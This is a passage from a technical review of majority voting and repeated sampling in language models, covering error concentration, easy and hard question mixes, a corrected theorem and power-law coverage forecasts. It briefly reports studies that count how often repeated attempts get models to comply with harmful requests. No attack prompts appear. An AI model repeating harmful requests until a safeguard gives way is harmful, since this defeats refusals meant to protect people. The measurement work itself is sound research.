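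A rough calculation separates the part of these gains that depends on how widely the wrong answers are scattered. If the success probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between zero and one, with the mean and spread that Bay and Yearick report, then about 81% of the problems have a success probability above one half for the 8-billion-parameter model and about 96% for the 70-billion one. The table compares these figures with the results of the actual vote, and adds GPT-OSS-20B on the 30 AIME problems, from Komiyama and colleagues' published tables.

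| Model and benchmark | One sample | Vote if all errors on a question matched | Actual vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, MATH-500 | 27% | 20% | 45% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, AIME 2025 | 74% | 83% | 90% |
| Llama-3-8B, GSM8K | 77% | about 81% | 87% |
| Llama-3-70B, GSM8K | 93% | about 96% | 97% |

The spread of wrong answers explains the entire gain for the 1B model on MATH-500, roughly half for the two models in the middle, and perhaps a third for the strongest. This makes sense because a correct answer with more than half the votes wins no matter how the wrong answers are spread. The spread should therefore be most informative on benchmarks that a model often gets wrong, and nearly irrelevant on those it has almost solved. On AIME, voting wins only two questions without a majority, so the exact proportion there means little.

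### Why the same wrong answers keep coming back

MATH and AIME are both free-response benchmarks, but their wrong answers can be spread quite differently. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, took 200 samples on each of 128 problems from each benchmark. On the problems where the most common answer was wrong, that answer accounted for between 65% and 87% of all errors on MATH and between 20% and 63% on AIME. A correct answer wins the vote when its share of the samples, q, exceeds c/(1 + c), where c is the top wrong answer's share of the errors. It would therefore have needed between 39% and 47% of the samples to win on these MATH problems, and between 17% and 39% on the AIME ones.

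Errors on MATH are more concentrated than one would expect from a free-response benchmark. Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk found that roughly half of models' errors fell on the distractors students chose most often, and the top wrong answer's share on MATH was even higher. The two measures differ, but the comparison suggests that free-response problems can have wrong answers that attract models at least as strongly as a well-written distractor does.

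However, these percentages come only from problems where the vote chose a wrong answer, which is more likely when one wrong answer is common. Errors across the whole of MATH are probably less concentrated. Some of the percentages also rest on very few cases, because the modal answer was wrong on as few as 3.9% of problems (five of 128) on both benchmarks.

When more than one model got a MATH problem wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time. Chance can hardly explain this agreement, because the answers are free-form. More likely, some problems make a particular mistake easy, such as counting one case twice, and different models make it.

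Denisov-Blanch and colleagues describe errors as strongly correlated across samples as well as across models. Repeated samples from one model don't affect each other; they agree because they all come from the same lopsided distribution, like independent rolls of a loaded die. Bay and Yearick checked this independence by comparing five separate runs of the 1B model and found almost no difference in its success rate on a given problem beyond ordinary sampling noise (a correlation of about 0.0007). Rerunning the model or restarting the session doesn't change the distribution.

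A control experiment in *Consensus is Not Verification* suggests that shared knowledge and tempting wrong answers only partly explain why models agree. Each of 10,000 prompts contained 32 random characters and told the model to choose A, B, C or D, so there was no correct answer to know. Some pairs of models still agreed more often than chance would predict, with a Cohen's kappa of up to 0.35. Kappa adjusts for each model's overall preference among the letters, so a shared preference for "B" doesn't explain the result. The models must have been responding to particular strings in similar ways. The results were similar at temperatures of 0 and 1.

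Denisov-Blanch and colleagues attribute this to biases that the models share. If they are right, some of the concentration comes from biases unrelated to the question's subject, and rewriting the distractors would not remove it. But 0.35 was the highest correlation among the pairs, and the task was a forced choice among four letters. The result shows that such biases exist, but not how much they contribute to repeated errors on a mathematics problem, where a model has a lot of relevant information to use.

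Denisov-Blanch and colleagues compared temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0 over 1,575 combinations of model and question, and the most common answer changed in only 2.9% of them. All of these questions had two possible answers, so a higher temperature could not spread the errors over several wrong answers. Free-response questions would be a better test. Bay and Yearick have preregistered one with at least 200 problems, at least 256 attempts at each, and a range of temperatures and prompts. They predict that settings which produce more effective answers will also produce a higher limit for the vote. This prediction is open to some doubt, because a higher temperature takes votes from the correct answer as well as from its rivals, and the vote improves only if the rivals lose more.

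Feng and colleagues found that voting errors fell smoothly as samples were added on their free-response benchmarks, while the error curves on their multiple-choice benchmarks often changed direction. They hypothesize that multiple-choice errors concentrate on a few wrong answers and free-response errors spread over many. This can only be a tendency, since concentration also varies a good deal within one format, as the difference between MATH and AIME shows.

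### Whether one figure can describe a whole benchmark

If concentration were similar on every question, we could predict the vote from the distribution of success probabilities and a single value of c. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, fitted a model of this kind to results from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3-70B-Instruct on MATH. They assumed that every problem had nine possible wrong answers, with the frequency of each a fixed fraction λ of the one before it. They estimated the distribution of success probabilities from coverage curves and then chose λ so that the predicted vote levelled off where the real one did.

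The fitted λ was 0.752 for the 8B model and 0.592 for the 70B model. With these values, the most common wrong answer accounts for 27% of the 8B model's errors and 41% of the 70B model's. The correct answer would then need 21% of the samples to be the most common answer for the 8B model, and 29% for the 70B model. Larger models may therefore make fewer mistakes but repeat the same ones more often, although the evidence is weak because the fit covers only two models and assumes an error pattern.

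Ellis-Mohr and colleagues set λ from the observed plateau, so the agreement at that end of the curve doesn't count as a successful prediction. The assumption of a uniform pattern also looks doubtful. On problems that the vote loses, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that the top wrong answer took between 65% and 87% of the errors, whereas a uniform pattern would put it between 27% and 41% there too. They used different models, but the gap is large enough to suggest that concentration varies widely from one problem to the next. An average value of c would then hide the questions that matter most, where one wrong answer dominates.

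### The cost of measuring the spread

The practical objection to this predictor is that it requires an answer key and many samples, and anyone who has those could measure the gain directly.

Needing an answer key is the smaller difficulty, because benchmarks come with one and calculating single-sample accuracy already requires it. The gap and the effective number of answers depend only on how often answers match, so they can be calculated without a key. They then show whether the vote has settled, which is enough for rules that stop sampling early, but not whether it has settled on the right answer.

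The number of samples needed is a serious problem. In Liu's scattered case, the most common of eight samples is the true modal answer only 48% of the time, so eight samples are weak evidence of which answer is ahead. A few hundred would be enough to tell, but anyone who has that many can count the votes and no longer needs a prediction.

Small samples also make answers look more concentrated than they are. Eight samples contain at most eight different answers, so putting their observed shares into 1/Σp² gives at most eight, even if the true figure is a hundred. Eight samples also form 28 pairs, and the share of those pairs that agree is an unbiased estimate of Σp². With an answer key, the share that agree on a wrong answer similarly estimates M. Each estimate is noisy for a single question, but averaging over a benchmark removes much of the noise.

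Another way to save compute on a benchmark with thousands of questions is to sample many answers to only a few hundred of them, chosen at random. This estimates the spread of errors, and the eventual gain, with perhaps a tenth of the compute. It saves little on benchmarks as small as GPQA Diamond and AIME.

Stored answers from other models might also help. If two models that both miss a MATH problem make the same mistake about half the time, an old pool of answers should identify some of the problems where a wrong answer is a strong rival to the correct one, before anyone samples from a new model. The pool would be less useful for a much stronger model, which may make different mistakes.

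Estimates from a few samples per question work best for the beginning of the curve. The average of q × [q(1 − q) − M] over all the questions is exactly the change in accuracy from one vote to three, and three samples per question are enough to estimate it. The end of the curve depends on which answer is most likely on each question, and a wrong answer can be ahead of the right one by only one percentage point. In the example with probabilities of 30% and 31%, pair counts would correctly show a gain of about three points from three votes, but not that accuracy eventually falls to zero.

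## The case for predicting the gain from the mix of easy and hard questions

On a question with only two possible answers, all wrong answers are the same, so more votes steadily raise accuracy if the model is right more than half the time and steadily lower it if the model is right less than half the time. Accuracy on a whole benchmark of such questions can still rise and then fall, because it averages questions whose accuracies move in opposite directions at different speeds. On this view, the gain from voting depends on how many questions the model usually gets right, how many it usually gets wrong, and how far its accuracy on each is from one half.

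### Curves that rise and then fall

The explanation comes from *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* by Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024). They voted over GPT-3.5's answers on four benchmarks, all in multiple-choice form: 151 high-school physics questions from MMLU, 817 questions from TruthfulQA (a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods), the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, and 500 claims from AVeriTeC, a fact-checking benchmark. They collected 400 answers to each question, simulated votes by drawing from those answers with replacement, and averaged the results over 1,000 runs. Accuracy often changed direction as the number of answers per vote increased. On MMLU Physics and AVeriTeC, for example, it rose and then fell.

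Two AVeriTeC claims illustrate why. The model must judge whether each claim is supported, refuted, subject to conflicting evidence, or impossible to judge on the evidence. For a claim about renewable energy in Iowa, it gave the correct answer 67% of the time and its most common wrong answer 29% of the time. For a claim that election officials would throw out all US ballots arriving after election day, it gave the correct answer 34% of the time and one wrong answer 56% of the time. With enough votes, the model gets the first claim right and the second wrong.

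A benchmark of just these two claims would have an accuracy of 50.5% with one vote, 53.3% with three and about 56% with eleven, before falling back toward 50% with more votes. The correct answer leads by 38 percentage points on the Iowa claim but trails by only 22 on the ballot claim, so extra votes raise accuracy on the Iowa claim sooner than they lower it on the ballot claim.

Chen and colleagues call a question easy if a vote over unlimited sampled answers gets it right, and hard if the vote gets it wrong. For GPT-3.5, 53% of the MMLU Physics questions were easy and 47% were hard. As more answers were sampled, accuracy rose on the easy questions and fell on the hard ones. This nearly follows from the definitions, since the questions were grouped by whether the vote ends up right or wrong. But the definitions don't determine how fast accuracy changes in each group, and the curve of average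 accuracy bends because the two groups change at different speeds.

They also tested a filtered vote, in which a language model reviews each sampled answer and only the answers it judges correct are counted. If it rejects all of them, all are counted. On MMLU Physics, the filtered vote produced the opposite curve, falling first and then rising. Filtering changes how often each answer is counted, and therefore which questions are easy (56% of them, in this case) and how close the votes are. It did not always improve accuracy. On TruthfulQA, the plain vote's best accuracy was higher than the filtered vote's.

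These experiments have some limits. Chen and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.1, which probably made the answers less varied than in most work on voting, and they reported no error bars. They also simulated up to 1,000 votes on AVeriTeC from only 400 stored answers, so the results for the largest numbers of votes mostly reflect which answer was most common among those 400.

### What two more votes change

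The two-answer case has an exact formula. Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability q and has cast an odd number of votes, 2m + 1. Two more votes can change the result only if the current margin is one vote.

If m votes are correct and m + 1 are wrong, the correct answer takes the lead when both new votes are correct, which has probability q². If m + 1 are correct and m are wrong, it loses the lead when both new votes are wrong, which has probability (1 − q)². The change in accuracy is therefore

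C(2m + 1, m) × qᵐ(1 − q)ᵐ⁺¹ × q² − C(2m + 1, m + 1) × qᵐ⁺¹(1 − q)ᵐ × (1 − q)².

The two binomial coefficients are equal, so this simplifies to

C(2m + 1, m + 1) × (q(1 − q))ᵐ⁺¹ × (2q − 1).

The sign of the factor 2q − 1 gives the direction of the change for any number of votes. It is positive when q is above one half and negative when q is below it.

The factor q(1 − q) determines how long the change continues. It is largest, at 0.25, when q is one half, and its exponent grows with each step, so small differences in the factor soon have a large effect. A question with a success probability of 90% can gain ten points from voting, and 7.2 of them come from the first two extra votes. A question at 40% can lose 40 points, but it loses only 4.8 from the first two extra votes. Questions with q far from one half settle early, so the later course of the curve depends on those with q close to one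 half.

If a model's single-sample accuracy is 60% on one question and 40% on another, the two cancel, and their average accuracy is 50% at every sample count. Liu uses this symmetry to describe all possible accuracy curves for two-answer questions. At each distance from 50%, only the surplus of questions on one side affects the curve's shape. If questions above 50% are at least as common as those below it at every distance, accuracy never falls as samples are added, even though the model gets some questions wrong most of the time.

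The curve for a more complicated mix can change direction several times. Liu constructs a mix whose curve changes direction infinitely many times, although the rises and falls of any two-answer curve total at most 50 percentage points.

### A mix that rises and then falls

One of Liu's examples has two groups of questions. The model has a 90% chance of answering each question correctly in the first group, which makes up 70% of the benchmark, and a 40% chance in the second, so single-sample accuracy is 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 40% = 75%. The figures in the table come from applying the formula to each group and weighting the result by the group's share of the benchmark.

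| Votes | Change from the questions at 90% | Change from the questions at 40% | Benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | | | 75.0% |
| 3 | +5.04 points | −1.44 points | 78.6% |
| 5 | +1.36 | −1.04 | 78.9% |
| 7 | +0.41 | −0.83 | 78.5% |
| 9 | +0.13 | −0.70 | 77.9% |
| 11 | +0.04 | −0.60 | 77.4% |
| No limit | | | 70.0% |

With seven votes, accuracy on the easy questions is 99.7% and can barely rise further, while accuracy on the hard questions is 29% and still falling toward zero. Overall accuracy drops below its starting value at 23 votes and tends to 70%, the share of questions whose modal answer is correct. Anyone who stopped measuring at five votes would see a gain of almost four points and miss the later decline.

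The peak can be calculated without drawing the curve. In the first step, the gain from the easy questions is 3.5 times the loss from the hard ones. In each later step, this ratio is multiplied by 0.375, which is the easy questions' q(1 − q) of 0.09 divided by the hard questions' 0.24. The ratio is 1.31 in the second step and 0.49 in the third, where the loss exceeds the gain, so accuracy peaks after the second step, at five votes.

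Chen and colleagues solve for the point where the gain and loss balance. If α is the share of easy questions, q₁ the success probability on them and q₂ the success probability on the hard ones, the best sample count is

n* = 2 × ln[α(2q₁ − 1) / ((1 − α)(1 − 2q₂))] / ln[q₂(1 − q₂) / (q₁(1 − q₁))].

For this mix, n* is 2 × ln(9.33)/ln(2.67), or about 4.6. The nearest odd number is five, which agrees with the table. With two possible answers and random tie-breaking, a vote over an even number of samples is exactly as accurate as a vote over one fewer, so four samples are no better than three.

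In the conference version of the paper, *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, Chen and colleagues compare the formula with simulated votes on 15 two-group mixes. The best number of samples ranges from 1 to 30, and they report that the formula's prediction matches the simulation for every mix.

The match is less impressive than it sounds, because the predictions appear to use the true success probabilities and shares rather than the listed estimates from 100 sampled questions. In one mix, half the questions have a success probability of 65% and half 40%, and the reported best count is 15. Using the estimated share of easy questions, 48%, would give about 12. But this error would lower accuracy by only about a tenth of a point, because the curve is very flat near its peak. So the formula may be useful even when the count it gives is somewhat wrong.

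No single sample count is ideal for a mixed benchmark. In Liu's example, a program that could tell easy questions from hard ones would take many votes on the easy ones and one answer on the hard ones, raising accuracy from 78.9% to 82%. Telling them apart without an answer key is difficult, and *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) finds that two tests that take little compute fail to prevent the losses.

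### A mix that dips before it rises

Liu also constructs a mix whose accuracy curve starts at 75% and bends the other way. The model is right every time on 7/12 of the questions, 60% of the time on another 5/24, and 20% of the time on the remaining 5/24.

The questions the model always gets right don't affect the change in accuracy, so the shape of the curve depends on the other two groups, which are equal in size. Accuracy on the 20% questions falls quickly at first because 20% is farther from one half than 60% is. Benchmark accuracy drops to 74.0% with three votes and 73.8% with five. By then, accuracy on the 20% questions can't fall much further, while accuracy on the 60% questions is still rising slowly. Benchmark accuracy starts to rise at seven votes, passes its starting value at 17, and approaches 79.2% as more votes are added.

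A researcher who tried three and five votes on this benchmark would probably conclude that voting was harmful. The eventual gain is over four points, but it takes about 40 votes to get half of it.

### The conditions for each shape

With one easy group and one hard group, two comparisons determine the shape. One is whether the first step goes up, which it does when

α × q₁(1 − q₁)(2q₁ − 1) > (1 − α) × q₂(1 − q₂)(1 − 2q₂).

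The other is which group is closer to one half, because that group determines the later steps. The hard group is closer if q₁ + q₂ is greater than 1, and the easy group is closer if the sum is less than 1.

| | Easy group closer to one half (q₁ + q₂ < 1) | Hard group closer to one half (q₁ + q₂ > 1) |
|---|---|---|
| First step up | Rises throughout | Rises, then falls |
| First step down | Falls, then rises | Falls throughout |

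If the groups are equally far from one half, the larger group determines the direction at every step. If the two sides of the inequality are equal, the first step is flat, and the group closer to one half determines the direction after that.

These conditions differ from the ones in Chen and colleagues' paper. Both versions of the paper correctly rewrite the first comparison as a minimum share of easy questions, but attach the wrong curve shapes to the conditions. For example, according to the theorem, accuracy rises and then falls when q₁ + q₂ is above 1 and the share of easy questions is *below* the minimum. In that case, accuracy actually falls at the first step and never recovers. The theorem about the best sample count has the same inequality the wrong way round, although its formula is right.

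The mistake seems to come from a step in the proof where Chen and colleagues infer from q₁ + q₂ > 1 that q₁(1 − q₁) is larger than q₂(1 − q₂), when it is actually smaller. In Liu's rise-then-fall example, q₁ + q₂ is 1.3, but the products are 0.09 for the easy questions and 0.24 for the hard ones. The printed theorem would predict a steady rise in this example, because the share of easy questions is 70% and the minimum is 40%, but accuracy falls after five votes.

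Chen and colleagues' own simulations agree with the corrected conditions:

- With success probabilities of 85% and 40%, accuracy rises and then falls.
- With 65% and 10%, it falls and then rises.
- With 85% and 10%, it rises throughout if 60% of the questions are easy, but dips first if only 40% are.

So the error affects the stated conditions and not the underlying explanation.

Research on human committees reached a similar result earlier. Galesic, Barkoczi and Katsikopoulos, in *Wisdom of Randomly Assembled Small Crowds*, found that moderate-sized groups are often the most accurate on average across tasks of varying difficulty. One condition for this is that accuracy on easy tasks is farther above chance than accuracy on difficult tasks is below it. With two options, that means q₁ + q₂ > 1. The Santa Fe Institute describes the typical case as an expert panel that faces mostly easy decisions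 and a few hard ones.

A benchmark that a model mostly solves may well have that kind of mix too, but accuracy can fall after its peak and still end above its starting point. If 90% of the questions in Liu's example were easy instead of 70%, accuracy would rise from 85% to 92.7% at seven votes and then decline toward 90%. Taking more than seven votes would waste computation and lose up to 2.7 points from the peak, but voting would still beat a single answer. The long-run gain is α(1 − q₁) − (1 − α)q₂, so voting lowers accuracy in the long run only if it loses more correct answers on hard questions than it gains on easy ones.

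### More than two possible answers

None of the four benchmarks that Chen and colleagues tested consists only of two-answer questions, so their theorem does not strictly apply. With more options, a success probability of one half no longer separates easy questions from hard ones. A question is easy if the model gives the correct answer more often than any single wrong answer. GPT-3.5 was right only 34% of the time on the ballot claim, but if its errors had been divided evenly among the other three options, each would have had 22% and the correct answer would have won the vote.

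The same change can remove the fall in accuracy from Liu's example. With four options and evenly spread errors, a question that the model answers correctly 40% of the time is easy, because it picks each wrong option only 20% of the time. Three votes then raise the benchmark accuracy from 75% to 81.9%, and with more votes it tends to 100% instead of 70%. If the model's errors on the hard questions all fall on one wrong option, those questions behave as they do with two answers. Success probabilities alone therefore aren't enough to work out the mix of easy and hard questions.

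*Which Answers Agree?* (2026) gives an example with 12 wrong responses. Vote accuracy is 20.5% if they all agree and 97.8% if they all differ, though the record of right and wrong responses is the same in both cases. So an evaluation log that records only whether each response was correct is not enough to sort questions into easy and hard.

When a question has several possible answers, accuracy on that question alone can also rise and then fall, as in the earlier example of a correct answer at 30% and a wrong one at 31%. So a falling curve on a multiple-choice benchmark is consistent with a mix of easy and hard questions, but doesn't prove that the mix caused the fall.

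The simple formula for two more votes also fails. Liu shows that if errors are spread evenly over the wrong options, the distribution of success probabilities still determines the whole curve, but the gains from each two additional votes no longer reduce to powers of q(1 − q).

Questions whose leading answers are nearly tied still take more votes to settle, and accuracy on hard questions still falls with more votes. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) finds that when a wrong answer leads, the chance that voting selects the correct answer falls exponentially toward zero. Bay and Yearick call this decline anti-scaling, because extra samples make a wrong answer look more certain even as coverage on the same question keeps rising.

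There is also some direct evidence that an average gain can combine gains on some questions with losses on others. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) divides questions into five groups by single-sample accuracy and finds that voting helps on easy questions but does nothing or causes harm on hard ones. The average gain is positive because easy questions dominate the sample.

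### Why single-sample accuracy cannot reveal the mix

Single-sample accuracy is the average success probability across questions, and many different mixes of easy and hard questions have the same average. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) gives the simplest contrast. Voting changes nothing if a model always gets some questions right and always gets the others wrong, but it eventually gets every question right if the model has the same success probability, above one half, on all of them.

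The table shows six two-answer benchmarks that all start at 75%. Five are Liu's examples, and the sixth has the same success probability on every question.

| Share of questions and success probability | 1 vote | 3 votes | 101 votes | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4 at 100%, 1/4 at 0% | 75% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| 2/3 at 100%, 1/3 at 25% | 75% | 71.9% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| 7/12 at 100%, 5/24 at 60%, 5/24 at 20% | 75% | 74.0% | 78.7% | 79.2% |
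| 7/10 at 90%, 3/10 at 40% | 75% | 78.6% | 70.6% | 70.0% |
| 24/49 at 100%, 25/49 at 51% | 75% | 75.3% | 78.6% | 100% |
| All at 75% | 75% | 84.4% | 100% | 100% |

The eventual change ranges from a loss of 8.3 points to a gain of 25. The benchmark with many questions at 51% eventually gains as much as any in the table, but its score barely changes over the first few votes and has risen by less than four points after 101 votes.

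Real models show the same ambiguity. On AIME 2025, GPT-OSS-20B and MetaStone-S1-32B answered the same questions in the same format and started with almost the same accuracy, but voting added about 16 points for GPT-OSS-20B and only 5 for MetaStone. The difference in gains amounts to three of the 30 questions, so its exact size is uncertain. The spread of the models' wrong answers may also have contributed to it.

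Taking a second sample per question gives some information about the mix. If q is the model's success probability on a question, the chance that exactly one of two samples is correct is the average of 2q(1 − q) across questions. This is high when q is near one half on many questions, and zero when the model is always right or always wrong on each question. In the two-answer case, Liu proves that a majority vote of three samples is more accurate than one sample if pairs with exactly one correct answer are more than twice as common as pairs with none. On a benchmark where every success probability is 75%, those shares are 37.5% and 6.25%, so the condition holds.

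It also holds for the mix where accuracy rises and then falls, in which 27% of pairs have exactly one correct answer and 11.5% have none. The test correctly guarantees a gain from three votes there, but with more votes accuracy eventually drops five points below its starting value.

Predicting the long-run result requires knowing whether each question's success probability is above or below one half. The questions near one half are the hardest to classify, and they determine the later part of the curve. Distinguishing a success probability of 51% from 50% by two standard errors takes about 10,000 samples. Chen and colleagues try to avoid most of that sampling by fitting a curve for each question to its accuracy at a few sample counts, then averaging the fitted curves to forecast the rest of the overall curve.

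## The case for extending a curve from early measurements

If accuracy changes smoothly with the number of samples, a researcher can forecast it by fitting a formula to early measurements and extending the curve, without knowing why the curve has that shape. Coverage is the easiest curve to forecast this way because it never falls and depends only on each question's success probability.

### Coverage grows smoothly

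In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) took 10,000 samples per problem on four sets of mathematics and programming problems, and 250 per problem on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real GitHub software issues. Coverage rose smoothly on all five. On SWE-bench Lite, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt and 56% within 250. Gemma-2B, a small model, went from 0.02% to 7.1% on programming contest problems. The models are now old, but researchers still use the logs from these experiments. Bay and Yearick took their GSM8K figures from them, and the Pythia result that Yona and colleagues attributed largely to lucky guessing comes from the same experiments.

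Brown and colleagues found that one formula describes most of the curves:

coverage ≈ exp(−a × n^−b),

where n is the sample count and a and b are positive numbers fitted separately for each model and benchmark. Once coverage is high, the share of problems still unsolved is roughly a × n^−b, which is a power law. The fit was poor in some cases, most visibly for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MiniF2F-MATH, where the model writes proofs for a proof checker.

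The same model's results on MATH can be used to estimate the exponent. Coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000, so the share of unsolved problems fell from 17.1% to 1.56%. An elevenfold drop for a hundredfold increase in samples corresponds to an exponent of about 0.52. This estimate is rough because the test had 128 problems, and 1.56% is only two of them.

Models from the same family also had curves of nearly the same shape. With the sample count on a logarithmic axis, one model's curve looked like another's shifted sideways, so raising coverage from one level to another took about the same multiple of samples for each model. If that holds for a new model in the family, a few samples would be enough to estimate how far to shift a curve drawn from an older model's logs. The estimate requires some correct answers among those samples, though, and none of the eight Pythia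 models solved a single programming contest problem in 10,000 attempts.

### Where the power law comes from

The power law seems odd at first, because a question with success probability q stays unsolved after n samples with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, which falls exponentially, faster than any power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) checked this in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* on 128 MATH problems and on 159 harmful requests that several commercial and open models had been trained to refuse. An attempt at a harmful request succeeded if the model complied. Every problem and request followed the exponential, but the average over them usually followed a power law.

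The power law comes from a tail of questions that the model very rarely solves. After n samples, most of the questions still unsolved are those with a success probability q below about 1/n, so the unsolved share falls only as fast as the share of questions below that threshold. If the density of q near zero is proportional to q^(b−1), both shares are proportional to n^−b. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that a density of this form produces the power law and that, under mild conditions, only such a density does.

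This also explains why attacks on Llama 3 8B Instruct were an exception, succeeding faster than any power law. Every request in the set got through within the available attempts, so there was no tail of rarely successful requests to produce a power law.

The Beta distribution makes the calculation explicit. It has two parameters, α and β, and its density is proportional to q^(α−1)(1 − q)^(β−1), so α controls how many questions lie near zero. The first sample solves a share α/(α + β) of the questions. The ones left over are harder than average, and after j samples the next one solves only α/(α + β + j) of those that remain. Multiplying the shares that survive each step gives the misses after n samples:

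β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + n − 1)/(α + β + n − 1).

For large j, each factor is close to 1 − α/j, so the product shrinks in proportion to n^−α. Bay and Yearick also give the constant. The misses approach Γ(α + β)/Γ(β) × n^−α, where Γ, the gamma function, extends factorials to fractions.

Halving the misses therefore takes 2^(1/α) times as many samples, or four times as many when α = 0.5. The table compares a benchmark with α = β = 0.5 to one where every question has a success probability of 50%. With α = β = 0.5, many questions have success probabilities near zero and many have probabilities near one.

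| Samples | Misses, Beta with α = β = 0.5 | Misses, every question at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 4 | 27.3% | 6.3% |
| 16 | 14.0% | 0.002% |
| 64 | 7.0% | practically none |
| 256 | 3.5% | practically none |
| 1,024 | 1.8% | practically none |

Both benchmarks have the same single-sample accuracy. On the first benchmark, going from 256 samples to 1,024 takes three times as much computation as drawing the initial 256 and solves another 1.8% of the questions.

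The reason benchmarks have this kind of tail is less clear. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that benchmark designers deliberately include questions of varying difficulty, and that researchers are more likely to write about a tidy power law than a messy curve. If the second reason matters much, a new benchmark may be harder to forecast than the published ones.

### Forecasting coverage on a small budget

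The obvious way to forecast the gains is to fit a straight line to the early points on logarithmic axes and extend it. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) list several faults in this method in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*. Ordinary regression treats the points as independent and equally reliable, but they all come from the same answers, and some are much noisier than others.

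A power law may also appear only at large sample counts. Suppose the misses are 0.9/n + 0.05/n^0.2, where n is the number of samples. The misses fall from 95% with one sample to 12.2% with ten, mostly because the first term shrinks quickly. A straight line through those two points on log-log axes predicts 0.2% at a thousand samples. The true figure is 1.3%, because nearly all the remaining misses come from the second term, which shrinks slowly.

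Another approach forecasts from the distribution of success probabilities. Schaeffer and colleagues sorted questions into bins by observed success rate and fitted a distribution to the bin counts. On synthetic data with a known exponent, this method estimated the exponent with about a tenth of the relative error of a straight-line fit. Kazdan and colleagues, several of whom had also worked on the earlier paper, later found that binning biases the fit toward hard questions, so it consistently underestimates coverage at large sample counts.

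Their replacement drops the bins. If a question's success probability comes from a Beta distribution, the chance of seeing s correct answers in b samples is

C(b, s) × B(s + α, b − s + β) / B(α, β),

where B is the beta function, the constant that makes a Beta density add up to one. The method picks the α and β that make the observed counts most likely across all the questions, and then calculates coverage at any sample count from the fitted distribution. A question with no correct answers needs no special treatment. Zero out of five is weak evidence that the question is hard and zero out of five hundred is strong evidence, and the formula weighs them accordingly.

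This also means that questions needn't all get the same number of samples. Kazdan and colleagues always give the next sample to the question with the fewest correct answers so far, choosing the least-sampled one if several tie. They do this because coverage at a thousand samples hardly depends on whether a question's success probability is 25% or 75%; the model will solve it either way. For a simpler estimator, they derive an ideal allocation in which a question with success probability q gets a share of the samples proportional to the square root of q(1 − q)^(2k−1), when the target is k samples. This share peaks at q = 1/(2k), so a forecast for a thousand samples should give the most samples to questions that the model solves about once in two thousand attempts.

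They tested the method on logs of 10,000 attempts at each of 100 to 200 problems, which covered mathematics, programming and harmful requests. In the main comparison, each forecast used 10,000 attempts in total, or 50 to 100 per problem. The new method came closest to the true curve across the models and datasets, and for some models its mean squared error was less than a tenth of the others'. The straight line often predicted coverage above 100%. This may be partly because the version they tested relates the logarithm of coverage directly to the logarithm of the sample count. The formula that Brown and colleagues fitted cannot exceed 100%.

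One synthetic test used 64 questions with success probabilities spread evenly between zero and one, a limit of 256 samples, and a target of coverage at a thousand samples. The new method's typical error, taken as the square root of the reported mean squared error, was 0.4 percentage points with equal sampling and 0.2 points when it concentrated on hard questions. The binned method was off by 17 and 5 points, respectively. But an even spread is a Beta distribution, so the new method assumed the right family of distributions. True coverage was also about 99.9%, so a forecast of 100% made without any samples would have been close.

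On real benchmarks the Beta distribution is only an approximation. More samples don't remove the resulting error, because the method converges on the best-fitting Beta distribution, which can still give the wrong coverage. Kazdan and colleagues also note that 10,000 attempts can't measure success probabilities below about one in ten thousand, while AI companies may need forecasts for several orders of magnitude more attempts. Where answers can be guessed, even an accurate forecast of coverage partly reflects lucky guesses.

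### Fitting the vote question by question

None of this carries over directly to voting. On MATH, coverage for Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose by 15.5 points between 100 and 10,000 samples, but the largest gain Brown and colleagues found from voting or a reward model over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%. In one way this makes voting accuracy easier to forecast, since predicting no change after 100 samples would have been nearly right. Forecasting is harder below 100 samples, where accuracy is still changing and may change direction.

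Chen and colleagues fit that stretch with a separate curve for each question. For a hard question, where a wrong answer is the most common one, they model the accuracy of a vote over n answers as

exp(−c₁n − c₂√n + c₃),

and for an easy question as one minus an expression of the same form. The constants c₁ and c₂ are positive, so each fitted curve moves in only one direction. The forecast for the benchmark is the average of these curves.

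The exponential has some theoretical support. With two possible answers, each additional pair of votes changes accuracy by less than the previous pair, and the ratio of successive changes approaches 4q(1 − q), as in exponential decay. The square-root term gives the fit some flexibility at small sample counts.

On AVeriTeC, a fact-checking benchmark, they fitted the curves to GPT-3.5's accuracy at 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 calls, then compared the forecast with measured accuracy at 100 randomly drawn numbers of calls. They report a high correlation and conclude that the curves can be used to find the best number of calls. They don't report the error in percentage points, which matters because a forecast that was three points too high everywhere would still correlate perfectly with measured accuracy.

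There are two other reasons for caution. AVeriTeC has four possible answers, so accuracy on a single claim can rise and then fall, which the fitted curves can't represent. The measurements also aren't very early. Finding the accuracy of a 100-call vote takes at least 100 answers per claim, or 50,000 for the 500 claims, and by then the answers already show what the vote will settle on for most claims.

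### What two answers per question determine

Liu uses much less data. The model answers each question twice, on a set with known answers, and Liu counts how often both answers are right, one is right or neither is. The method applies to tasks with two possible answers.

Suppose a model answers each of 1,000 questions twice, getting both answers right on 700, one right on 220 and both wrong on 80. Its single-sample accuracy is 70% plus half of 22%, or 81%. This is the average of q, the chance that a sampled answer to a given question is right. The chance that two answers to the same question are both right is q², so the average of q² is 700/1,000, or 0.70.

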